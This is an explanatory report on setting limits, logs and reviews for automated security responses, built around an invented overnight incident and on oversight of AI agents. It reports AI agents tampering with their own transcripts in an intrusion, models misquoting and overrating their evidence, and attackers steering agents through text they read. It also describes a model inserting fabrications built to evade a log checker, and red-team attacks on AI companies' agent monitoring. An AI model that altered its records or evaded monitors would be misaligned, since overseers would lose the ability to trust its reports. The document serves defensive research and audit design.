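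Sampling could also have tested the interpretation. At the assumed pace, reading the full transcripts behind 20 randomly chosen machine-written episodes would have taken a person 1,000 hours, about seven times what the team had, and would have given only a rough error rate. Shorter extracts would be quicker to check, but the excerpts were hard to judge because they lacked context.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. The reading estimate supports this conclusion. Even if it is a hundred times too high, 650 hours would still be more than four times their 144. But they are less confident in their understanding of this attack than of simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand. Many separate records support their broad findings, such as that the message board existed and that hundreds of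 agents took part, so these findings would probably hold even if the analysis agents made a few mistakes. The accounts of what a particular agent did and why are less certain, because in some cases no person read enough of the transcript to confirm them.

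## Limits set before an incident

Months before the 02:14 incident, the company knew that its order-processing servers took orders all night. It could have decided then, with no attack under way, that software must not disconnect them without a person's approval. Organisations record such decisions in the standing authority they give their software.

### Writing a standing authority

The table shows an invented standing authority for that company.

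| Part | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Disable an account; disconnect a machine from the network |
| Conditions | One account logs in to five or more machines within a minute |
| Protected systems | Order-processing and backup servers, which software may not disconnect without approval |
| Maximum reach | 10 disconnections a minute and 30 a night |
| Expiry | The whole authority lapses after 90 days unless managers renew it |
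| Changes | The security manager and the head of operations must both agree |

These limits would have kept both order-processing servers online at 02:14, but the software would have needed until 02:16 to disconnect 30 of the other 38 machines. The remaining eight would have stayed on the network until a person raised the limit.

The list of protected systems works only if someone keeps it up to date. If the company replaces a server and forgets to add the new one, the software will treat it like any other machine. *Assume autonomy*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, sets four conditions for autonomous defence. The first is context, meaning that software must know what a machine is for and what depends on it. The others are tight limits that people loosen gradually, quick reversal, and an explanation of why the software acts.

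The last row matters because the attacker at 02:14 held an administrator account. If any administrator could edit the authority, the attacker could have set the maximum reach to zero before starting.

Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the company Dariel, told IT-Online that an organisation's leaders should choose which processes nobody may interrupt. For the rest, they might accept that one or two percent of automated actions will be wrong and that someone will have to reverse them by hand. At 600 actions a day, that means six to twelve reversals. But a percentage is a poor limit when some mistakes do much more harm than others, because wrongly disconnecting one order server can do more damage than wrongly disconnecting hundreds of laptops.

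### Rules in the prompt and rules outside it

If the software is an AI agent, people can write the limits into its instructions or build them into the systems that carry out its actions. Slankamenac prefers the second. He thinks an agent will probably obey a prompt telling it not to disable privileged accounts without approval. But if the limit really matters, he says, the agent shouldn't have permission to disable those accounts without an approval step.

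*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 200 closed incidents from one SOC in the financial sector. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommended actions from a list of five: collect forensic evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator passwords, block outgoing traffic to an address, and restore a machine. Isolating or restoring a machine needed approval. Each model planned its response to every incident twice, once with the rules in its prompt and once without, which gave 800 plans. A fixed checker, a program with no language model, then deleted any isolation or restoration for which the case file showed no approval.

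| Model | Plans that broke a rule, without the rules in the prompt | Plans that broke a rule, with the rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The written rules helped GPT-5.2 slightly and made Claude's plans far worse. Barbieri and colleagues don't establish why. One guess is that rules about restoring machines led Claude to suggest restoring them. Results barely changed when the researchers repeated the experiment, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

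The checker changed 56% of the plans and deleted 466 actions, of which 431 were restorations and 35 were isolations. It never deleted a step that the SOC's own analysts had taken in the same case. This is less impressive than it sounds because the analysts' records contained no restorations, and the 35 isolations match in number those that only the models had proposed.

The analysts broke no rules in any of the 200 cases, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had no approval logs and inferred approval from the type of task recorded. Some of the 466 deleted actions may have been sensible proposals that a supervisor would have approved. Barbieri and colleagues tried a second setting in which the checker holds such actions for a person instead of deleting them. This setting keeps useful proposals but adds to the analysts' queue.

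The models only made recommendations, so the study doesn't show how an agent behaves when a checker blocks it during an attack, or whether the deletions would have helped the company. Two of the four rules never applied because no case met their conditions. One required isolation after a particular sign of remote control, and the other required analysts to collect evidence before restoring a machine. The field for each machine's importance copied the severity of the incident, so the case files had no independent record of importance. A checker with only this information couldn't have protected the order-processing servers.

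Newer models may follow written rules more reliably, but the experiment is a good reason not to rely on a prompt to enforce an important limit.

### When to act without waiting

The managers who write a standing authority still have to choose which actions need approval. They can do this by comparing the expected cost of waiting with the expected cost of a wrong action. Let $p$ be the chance that the alert is right, $D$ the expected loss from waiting if it is right, and $C$ the cost of acting if it is wrong. Software should act without waiting when:

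$$p \times D > (1-p) \times C$$

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the alert is right, and that waiting for a person during a real attack would cost $50,000. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.7 × $50,000, or $35,000.

| Action | Cost if wrong ($C$) | Expected cost of a wrong action | Result | Act only if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $500 | $150 | Act | 1% |
| Isolate an order server | $400,000 | $120,000 | Wait for a person | 89% |

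The last column is $C/(C+D)$, the value of $p$ at which the two sides are equal.

While it waits, the software can page an analyst and take a less disruptive action, such as disabling the stolen account or blocking the server's connections to other company machines but still letting customers' orders through. Each of these actions has a lower $C$ and may well pass.

$D$ and $C$ both depend on how quickly the company can reach someone, $D$ because it covers only the loss that occurs before a person could act. Suppose the company loses 644 orders, worth $400,000, if nobody reconnects its servers until 07:36. If an on-call analyst reconnects them at 02:25, it loses only 22 orders, worth about $14,000, and the expected cost of a wrong isolation falls to about $4,000. If the attacker would still do $50,000 of damage before 02:25, isolating the server now passes. A company that can wake someone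 quickly can therefore let its software do more.

The rule includes the cost of an outage only when the alert is wrong, but isolating a server that is infected also stops orders. The company should subtract that loss from $D$, which makes automatic isolation harder to justify for any machine the company can't easily do without.

### Where the rule breaks

Poor estimates of $p$ matter most for expensive actions. The laptop passes at any $p$ above 1%, so a rough guess is enough. But software that reports 95% when the true figure is 70% will isolate the order server, at an expected cost of $120,000, to avoid an expected loss of $35,000. In the position paper *From Promise to Peril*, Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues (2025) warn that language models can confidently invent an infeasible attack path and so cause needless countermeasures, but they don't measure how often this happens. The estimate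 also has to be about the particular machine, because at 02:14 the software was right about the stolen account but wrong about the two servers.

Attackers can deliberately make $p$ misleading. If software disconnects every machine that a stolen account has logged in to, an attacker can stop the company's orders by using such an account to log in to the order-processing servers. An AI agent also reads emails, logs and web pages, and Slankamenac warns that attackers may use such text to push it towards a particular action. Last year's record of correct alerts is a poor guide to these risks, because nobody may have been trying to trigger a response then. Forbidding the software to disconnect the servers prevents this kind of shutdown, but an attacker who learns which machines are exempt can hide on them, so the software needs to monitor those machines more closely than the rest.

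One mistake can also affect many machines at once. The rule treats each decision separately, but if a single false alert covers $n$ laptops, the cost grows with every laptop while the loss from the suspected attack may stay at $50,000. Isolating all of them passes only if:

$$0.7 \times 50{,}000 > 0.3 \times 500 \times n$$

This holds up to 233 laptops. A company could set its maximum reach with a calculation like this, although the real limit is probably lower, because if 200 people are all unable to work at the same time, they can't cover for each other.

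### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

The update sent new rules for spotting attacks to CrowdStrike's sensor, a program on each customer's machines. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), rules of this type had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20. This did no harm while the last field accepted any value, as it had in CrowdStrike's tests and in the first four rules of the type. One of the two rules released on 19 July required a specific value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and because part of the sensor runs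 in the core of Windows, the whole machine crashed.

CrowdStrike's automatic checker for such rules approved this one because it was also designed for 21 values. A fixed checker repeats an error like this every time it checks the same input.

The company already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It skipped these stages for rule updates so that it could respond quickly to new threats. For this update, it relied on its checker, a stress test from March, and the success of earlier rules.

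Withdrawing the update protected machines that came online later but didn't repair those that had already crashed. On 29 July, ten days after the outage, CrowdStrike reported that the number of its Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

By August 2024, CrowdStrike had corrected the mismatch, made the sensor check for missing values, and begun testing every field with specific values. New rules now go to a small group of machines first, then to larger and larger groups. The company collects data at each stage and rolls a rule back if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose when and where to receive updates. This is CrowdStrike's own account, but the company also hired two outside firms to review its code.

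Staged rollout delays protection for the last groups and catches only faults that show up in the early ones. A wrong disconnection is much harder to notice than a crash, because the software carried out the action it selected and will report success.

The comparison with an automated response is also weak because the July update was a routine release, and holding it back for a few hours would probably have done little harm. At 02:14, the software couldn't disconnect one machine and observe it for an hour before moving on to the next. But the company could have introduced changes to its playbook in stages. The software might only recommend a new rule's actions for a month, then apply them to ten laptops, and later to the rest of the network.

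### What "reversible" leaves behind

Slankamenac would let software take limited, easily undone actions, such as isolating a single machine, with little or no approval. Being able to switch a setting back does not by itself make an action easy to undo.

| Action | What a person can restore | What the company may still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a laptop | The connection | The employee's working time |
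| Disconnect an order server | The connection | Every order missed in the meantime |
| Disable an account | Access | Overnight jobs that ran under the account |
| Block an outside address | The traffic | Messages and sales refused in the meantime |
| Reset administrator passwords | Access, with new passwords | Work that stops until staff update every program that used the old ones |
| Restore a machine from a backup | A working machine | Recent data and evidence of the attack |

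The first two rows describe the same technical action with very different consequences, so a standing authority that permits "reversible actions" is too vague. Restoring a machine is perhaps the hardest action in the table to undo, even though it sounds like a repair, so Barbieri and colleagues wanted people to collect evidence first.

Rollback also takes time, about four hours if one person checks each of the 40 machines before reconnecting it. An automatic rollback would be faster, but it could reconnect infected machines. It also needs a record of what each setting was before the software changed it. Before any rollback can start, someone or something has to notice the mistake.

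### Caps, expiry and stop controls

A cap on actions per minute gives people time to notice a mistake, but it slows a correct response just as much. The total number of actions also needs a limit. Without one, software allowed ten disconnections a minute could cut off more than 3,000 machines between 02:14 and 07:30. Attackers can also exploit a cap by triggering false alerts on unimportant machines until the software has used up its allowance.

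Automatic expiry helps when nobody is awake. If every disconnection had lapsed after 30 minutes unless an analyst renewed it, the company would have lost about 60 orders instead of 644. But the infected machines would also have reconnected after 30 minutes, and an attacker could wait for that. Expiry is therefore best for machines whose absence would do more harm than a short infection, preferably with a check for suspicious programs before they reconnect.

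The standing authority as a whole should also expire after 90 days, so that managers have to reread it before renewing it. If they forget to renew it, the software will have to wait for approval at night, when the people who can give it are asleep.

A stop control halts all automated actions. No person could have used one within nine seconds, and stopping the software at 02:15 wouldn't have reconnected anything. A stop control is more useful when a mistake continues for longer, as the CrowdStrike update did for 78 minutes. It also has to work when the software has disabled the account of the person trying to use it. If every administrator can use it, a stolen administrator account may be enough to turn off the company's defences.

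Some stop controls trigger automatically when activity passes a limit. US exchanges have had automatic trading halts since the 1980s, and a severe market disruption one afternoon showed where they worked and where they failed.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

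This limit kept the program's share of the market steady, so if trading volume doubled in a panic, the program would sell twice as fast. A security team would make the same mistake if it let software disconnect up to 5% of the machines with alerts, because a burst of false alerts would raise the limit when it was most needed. A limit set as a fixed number of machines would not rise with the alerts.

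The program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., as prices fell rapidly. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that longer-term sellers together sold about 80,000 in that time, so the program accounted for less than half of their selling.

At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds to prevent a chain of orders from pushing the price outside a set range. Traders and their programs could still enter or cancel orders during the pause. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Five seconds is too short for a person to assess a market, but it gave other programs time to enter buy orders.

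The pause covered only that contract. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the fall wasn't broad enough to trigger the market-wide halts.

Many trading firms had their own stop controls, and the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues (2011) notes that many high-speed trading programs shut down until senior staff could review and reset them. The shutdowns were sensible for each firm, but they took buyers out of the market when sellers most needed them. Automated defences could fail in a similar way if an attack that triggered unusually many alerts made them all stop and wait for a manager.

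The regulators then introduced new limits, in force from 2010 and 2013.

| Limit | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stock pause, 2010 | A share price moves 10% within five minutes | Trading in that share stops for five minutes |
| Limit up-limit down, 2013 | A share price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays there for 15 seconds |
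| Revised market-wide halt, 2013 | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | A 15-minute halt at 7% or 13%, except late in the day, and closure for the day at 20% |

The first version sometimes misfired because it reacted to completed trades, so a single erroneous order could stop trading in a share. Its replacement prevents the extreme trade. A cap on automated responses should work the same way, by refusing the 31st disconnection instead of raising an alarm after it.

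The committee also worried that a series of five-second pauses would leave time only for programs to respond. It asked regulators to consider longer pauses if the first one failed, and questioned whether large selling programs should ever trade far below the market price "without a pause for human review". A SOC could layer its limits in the same way. Its software would stop at 30 disconnections and page an analyst, and there would be a second, higher limit that only a manager could raise.

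Trading is easier to halt safely than automated security responses. An exchange controls every trade in its own contracts, can see from prices when something is going wrong, and can cancel some trades afterwards. Even so, the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee believed that traders became more uncertain because it was unclear when trades would be cancelled. A company has no comparable measure for telling when its software has disconnected too many machines, since 40 may be far too many in a false alarm but too few in a real attack. A trading halt also stops both buyers and sellers, whereas an attacker keeps going when the defender's software pauses. A company that caps its automated responses therefore needs someone on call who can raise the cap within minutes.

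## Records and reviews after an incident

At 07:30 the security manager reads that security software has contained an attack. The manager can check this only if there is a record of the software's inputs, decisions and actions. The company also needs that record to find out whether the software stayed within its standing authority. Every SOC collects logs, but mostly to catch attackers, so the logs may lack what a reviewer needs to judge the software's response.

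### What the record must hold

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to explain an agent's mistake: all of the model's inputs and outputs, the exact version and settings, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. A reviewer of an automated response also needs to know who permitted the action. The table shows an invented record for one of the two order-processing servers.

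| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The alert, and a login to this server by the administrator account at 15:40 the day before | Whether anything pointed to an infection |
| Versions | Response software 4.2; model version, settings and random seed | Whether the same inputs lead to the same choice again |
| Alternatives | Block the server's connections to other company machines but let orders through | Whether a less disruptive action was available |
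| Authority | Playbook for stolen accounts, version 3, approved in March | Whether anyone had permitted the action |
| Action | Disconnect the server from the network | Whether the summary describes it correctly |
| Time | 02:14:06 | Whether the software had already disabled the account |
| Result | Server offline, order service stopped | Whether the action worked and what it cost |

The first row shows the mistake. The only evidence against the server was a login made while the real administrator was at work, more than ten hours before the attack began to spread.

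The alternatives considered are the least reliable part of the record. There are none to record when the response came from a playbook. An AI agent may write down its reasoning, but Ezell and colleagues caution that this doesn't always match how it reached its decision. The cost in the last row has to come from the order system, because security software doesn't normally count orders.

A reviewer also needs a precise claim to test. "The software acted within its authority" is too vague. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) says the company should state four things before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A more precise claim might be "every disconnection between 02:14 and 02:15 complied with version 3 of the playbook". One unauthorised disconnection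 would contradict it. To support it, the reviewer has to match all 40 disconnections to the playbook and find evidence that there were no others. If the logs for that minute are lost, the claim is undecidable, and Zhao says the reviewer should name the missing record.

Records also need to show exactly what a person approved. In Zhao's invented example, a user clicks "confirm" in an agent's chat window and the agent emails a file to a journalist. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions has no confirmation for that recipient and file, so the email broke the firm's policy. Similarly, a click on "isolate affected machines" doesn't show that anyone approved disconnecting an order server.

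### Who writes the record

If the program that disconnects machines is also the only one that logs the disconnections, its log can be wrong without anyone noticing. An ordinary design fault can cause this. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports one in SWE-agent, a widely used program that runs a language model on coding tasks. SWE-agent accepts one command at a time. When the model sent several together, SWE-agent rejected them, requested a single command, and saved neither the model's reply nor the rejection. This fault or a similar one left incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in those records showed that anything was missing.

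Records can also be wrong because someone altered them deliberately. At 02:14, the attacker might have been able to edit the software's log with the stolen administrator account. Agents can tamper with records too, as some did with their own transcripts in the July intrusion. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI agents as security-critical infrastructure.

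Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A language model audited the source code, and a second model produced the same result for 15 of the 16. These are general frameworks, so commercial security products may keep better records.

One remedy is to keep a separate log outside the agent program. In one study, this log recorded the program's traffic with the model at one point, and the processes it started and the files it changed at another. A simple program then compared the log with the agent's own record. Entries found only in the outside log were omissions from the agent's record, and entries found only in the agent's record were inventions or alterations. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, this comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84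 unaltered records.

A security operations center (SOC) already has systems that could keep a second record of the security software's actions. The network equipment that disconnects a machine can log the change, and so can the directory that disables an account. If the network log shows 40 disconnections and the software's log shows 38, someone should investigate the two missing entries. The network log doesn't record why a server was disconnected, though, and it adds little protection if an attacker can use a stolen administrator account to edit both logs.

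Two logs can also contain the same false information. Dai and colleagues built a case in which the agent program changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the record. The log of model traffic contained the false result, but the process log revealed the failure in all 11 runs where one had occurred, because it included the test program's own exit code. A company whose sensors feed wrong data to its defence software would need a similar independent measurement.

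### How a hash chain works

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find other data with the same one. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, calculates the hash of entry $i$ from the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents $e_i$:

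$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, e_i)$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining the pieces end to end. With invented hashes, cut to four characters, part of the night's log might look like this:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14:04, disable administrator account | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:14:05, disconnect laptop | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | 02:14:06, disconnect order server | b402 | 19fa |

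If somebody changes "order server" to "laptop" in entry 3, a checker recalculates the hash, gets something other than 19fa, and reports a break. If somebody deletes entry 2, entry 3 still refers to b402, which doesn't match the hash of the entry now before it.

*NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, traces this old idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. It credits Schneier and Kelsey with a version that protects entries written before an attacker takes over the machine. For example, an attacker who gained control at 02:14 couldn't secretly change entries from the previous afternoon.

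Anyone who can rewrite a whole log protected by a plain hash chain can also recalculate every hash. One remedy is to include a secret key in the calculation. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries in short logs with a keyed chain. The checker caught all of them, as expected mathematically when the attacker doesn't have the key.

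None of the 500 attempts removed entries from the end. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log that has been cut short still looks complete. The company therefore has to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere the attacker can't reach, which is called anchoring. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests anchoring after every privileged action where the risk is high. With hourly anchors at 02:00 and 03:00, an attacker could rewrite the record of the whole incident before the second anchor. An outside anchor also matters if the people under review run the log. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a log run by the organisation itself may reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the organisation.

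A lot of work has gone into hash chaining, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists several projects and a draft internet standard. But a chain protects an entry only after it has been written. If the software wrongly recorded at 02:14:06 that the order server was infected, the chain will preserve that mistake. Dai and colleagues made an agent program leave the model's reply out of its record in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. All 28 records passed the program's hash-chain check.

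### Checking the summary against the record

The simplest way to make a summary checkable is to link each claim to the log entries that support it. A link to the 15:40 login would let the manager see how weak the evidence against the order server was.

A language model can get the links wrong too. Dai and colleagues had three models answer questions about agent runs and quote the passages they relied on. Depending on the model, 4% to 15% of the quotations weren't in the material. The models also overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words, by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. An ordinary program should therefore check whether each linked entry exists, whether the machine and time match, and who wrote it.

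Links let reviewers check only the claims that a summary makes. To find omissions, the company has to start with the log and compare the summary against it. A program could list every action on machines marked as important in the inventory, then check whether the summary names each machine. For the 02:14 incident, the list would have two lines.

Reviewers can also find omissions by having a different model write a second summary. If each model omits critical details in 35% of cases, the rate in Kramer and colleagues' study, and the models' errors are independent, both will omit something critical in about 12% of cases (0.35 × 0.35). But if the second model fails in 80% of the cases where the first one fails, both will fail in 28% of cases, and the second summary will help little.

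The two models are likely to make some of the same errors. Both may receive the same filtered evidence, with nothing in it to show that the servers were healthy, and models from different companies can have similar tendencies. The three models in Dai and colleagues' study came from three vendors, and all overrated their evidence. Reviewers therefore have good reason to open the logs when two summaries disagree, but agreement is only weak evidence that both are right. The second model would probably add more if it were given different material, such as the network equipment's log and the inventory, and asked a different question, such as which services the response interrupted.

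### Replaying the incident

A reviewer can also replay the incident. The first kind of replay gives the software the same inputs to see whether it makes the same choice. A fixed playbook needs only one run, but an agent built on a language model may choose differently each time, so the reviewer should repeat the test and count how often it makes each choice. If it disconnects the order servers in 30 of 100 runs, the outcome that night was partly chance, and a slight change to the instructions may not prevent it from happening again.

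Rerunning the system after an incident requires the same model version, settings, surrounding code and tool data, so Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep them. A company that rents its model from a vendor may find that version withdrawn or replaced. The investigators of the July intrusion couldn't run the model behind most of the activity.

The second kind of replay changes the response. A reviewer could copy the network into a simulation, isolate the other 38 machines, leave the order servers online and let a simulated attacker continue. If the attacker reached an order server in 12 of 100 runs, the company could compare a risk of roughly 12% with the certain loss of orders that night. Replay also reduces hindsight bias, because the reviewer sees outcomes other than the one that happened.

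The accuracy of the 12% figure depends on how realistic the simulated attacker is. A real attacker might have gone straight for the order servers once the laptops disappeared. The inputs recorded at 02:14 can't show whether that would have happened, because they end where the real response changed events. Such a replay is better for comparing two playbooks than for deciding what would have happened on a particular night.

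### How many responses to review

Nobody can examine every response this closely. At 600 actions a day the company has 18,000 in a 30-day month. Suppose reviewers choose 300 at random, or ten a day, which takes an hour a day at six minutes each. If 1% of responses are faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The same calculation limits what a clean sample can show. If reviewers find no faults in 300 random responses, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 1%, because a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time at any higher rate. (This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of responses reviewed.) A 1% rate would still mean 180 faulty responses that month.

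Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, severe errors. Each of the 18,000 actions has a one in 60 chance of selection, so the chance that the sample includes either order server is:

$$1 - \left(\frac{59}{60}\right)^2 \approx 0.033$$

The reviewers would miss both servers about 97% of the time, and the fault rate in the month's report might be accurate and still near zero. The company should therefore review every action on an important machine, every response that cuts off more than, say, ten machines, and every action that someone later reversed or complained about. It should leave these cases out when estimating the overall fault rate, because they are probably worse than average.

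A sample of actions also contains no attacks that the software dismissed. Reviewers need a separate random sample of closed alerts to find those.

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise the faults they see. Dai and colleagues tested this with altered records of agent runs. Three volunteers read each record, and by majority vote they identified 37% of the altered ones. Of the three language models tested, two identified 49%, and the third identified 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Spotting a careful alteration in a coding record is a different task from judging a containment decision, so the second column below is only illustrative.

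| Random reviews | Chance of finding a fault if reviewers recognise all of them | Chance if they recognise 37% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 31% |
| 300 | 95% | 67% |
| 800 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

If reviewers catch only 37% of faulty responses, finding no faults in a sample of 300 only rules out fault rates above about 2.7%. The volunteers also wrongly marked 10% of the unaltered records as altered. At that rate, reviewers checking 300 responses, three of them faulty, would flag about 30 sound responses and one faulty one, and someone would have to sort them out. More reviews won't help much if the reviewers don't know which machines process orders or what the playbook allows.

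### Drills and planted faults

A company can test how well its reviewers recognize mistakes by adding responses with known mistakes to the month's sample, without telling the reviewers which they are. If they find 15 out of 20, the estimated recognition rate is 75%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. Zhao has proposed, but not yet run, a harder version in which testers also delete some of the records, so that "undecidable" is sometimes the right answer.

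Drills test the steps that come before the review. A staged attack at 02:14 on a spare machine would show how long the on-call analyst takes to open the alert and whether the summary mentions what the software cut off. The drill has to start with the raw signals, so that it also tests how the software rates them. Hugging Face's software raised an alert in July but didn't rate it high enough to page anyone. A drill that started with a high-severity alert would have tested the paging but missed that problem. Staff also need a reliable way to tell afterwards which alerts were staged, or someone may dismiss a real attack as a drill.

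Published results are scarce, but outsiders have tested how two AI companies monitor their own agents. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR described a similar three-week test at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses. Both companies had built their monitoring specifically to watch agents, so an ordinary SOC's first serious drill will probably find weaknesses too.

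A second round of testing can show whether the repair worked. Dai and colleagues gave a language model the rules of their comparison program and asked it to insert a fabrication the program would miss into each of 50 records. The model found one way to do this, which was to reuse a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. The researchers changed one line of the program and told the model about the change. In the second round, the model failed on all 50 records. However, the stricter program wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records in one format, where the original had flagged none.

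### Outside investigators

An internal review is limited because the people who approved the playbook may also decide whether it worked. In US civil aviation, an independent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and can demand evidence from airlines and manufacturers. Flight recorders also give it an account that doesn't depend on what the crew or the airline chooses to report.

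Ezell and colleagues describe a classification that aviation investigators use to look beyond the last mistake. In the 02:14 incident, the unsafe act was disconnecting two healthy servers, and investigators who stopped at that level would probably recommend a better detector. The preconditions included an inventory that didn't show what the servers did. Supervision failed if a manager approved the playbook with a few laptops in mind, and the organisation contributed if it had nobody on call.

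The US government applied the aviation model to computer security in February 2022, when it created the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board brought together experts from government agencies and companies to investigate serious breaches and recommend changes, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2025). Its reports covered the Log4j software flaw, the Lapsus$ criminal group and the 2023 theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft's systems. Microsoft had published a likely cause of the email breach, later told the board it was inaccurate, and corrected the public account only after the board had asked about it repeatedly. An outsider who had read only Microsoft's summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

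The Cyber Safety Review Board was weaker than the NTSB. It relied on voluntary cooperation, and CISA, the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency, managed and funded it (MeriTalk). In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members, as Axios reported in *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the department's aim of "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a suspected Chinese intrusion into US phone and broadband networks, according to *Cyber Safety Review Board* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

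The following month, a senior official told senators that the department would reconstitute the board "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Members of Congress have since proposed replacements. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November 2026, a bipartisan group proposed a board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Even a revived board would take only major cases, so a company that wrongly disconnected two servers would still have to arrange its own outside review.

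### The cost of recording everything

After the crash of May 2010, US regulators struggled to piece together trades from many separate exchanges. In 2012 one of those regulators, the SEC, ordered a single database called the Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks trading across US shares and options. It is probably the most ambitious attempt to record an automated system for later review. It has also been expensive and slow, and brokers didn't begin reporting to it until 2020.

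In 2016 the SEC estimated that the consolidated audit trail would cost $55.8 million a year to operate, but its budget was more than $248 million in 2025 and about $156 million in 2026 (PolicyRisk, *SEC Probes Audit Trails*, 2026). A federal court invalidated the funding plan in July 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win*, 2025), and the SEC approved a revised one in its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026). The SEC then cut costs further, partly by shortening how long the database keeps data (XBRL International, *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail*, 2026). Investigators therefore cannot look back as far.

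In April, the SEC (2026) opened a comprehensive review of the database. Deloitte's *SEC Requests Feedback on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) lists the subjects, including privacy, civil liberties and data security. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA objects to the privacy risks and cost overruns. SIFMA represents brokers, who bear some of the cost, but its privacy concern doesn't depend on who pays. The SEC is considering running the database itself, though changes aren't expected before late 2027, according to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*.

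One company's record of automated responses is far smaller. In Dai and colleagues' test, the outside log needed about 1.1 times the space of the records it checked, or 2.8 times in the form they stored it. The daily hour of review would probably cost more than the storage.

Keeping records for review can compromise privacy, because the inputs to a security decision can include staff emails, browsing and locations. *aiAuthZ* offers a partial solution. It encrypts the sensitive contents and builds the chain of records from their hashes, so a company can later make the contents unreadable without breaking the chain. A reviewer could then still see that the software disconnected a server at 02:14:06, but not the email that prompted it, so the company should finish its review before making the contents unreadable. It may have little time to do so. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic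 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and kept nothing under agreements with some approved customers. They recommend a standard period that companies extend if an incident needs investigation.

### Access and secrecy

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal for independent investigations of AI agents that METR published on 28 July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face intrusion became public. AI companies would log incidents systematically, and outside researchers would lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived anyone. They would then look for causes in the agents' training and check whether the company's planned fix addresses them.

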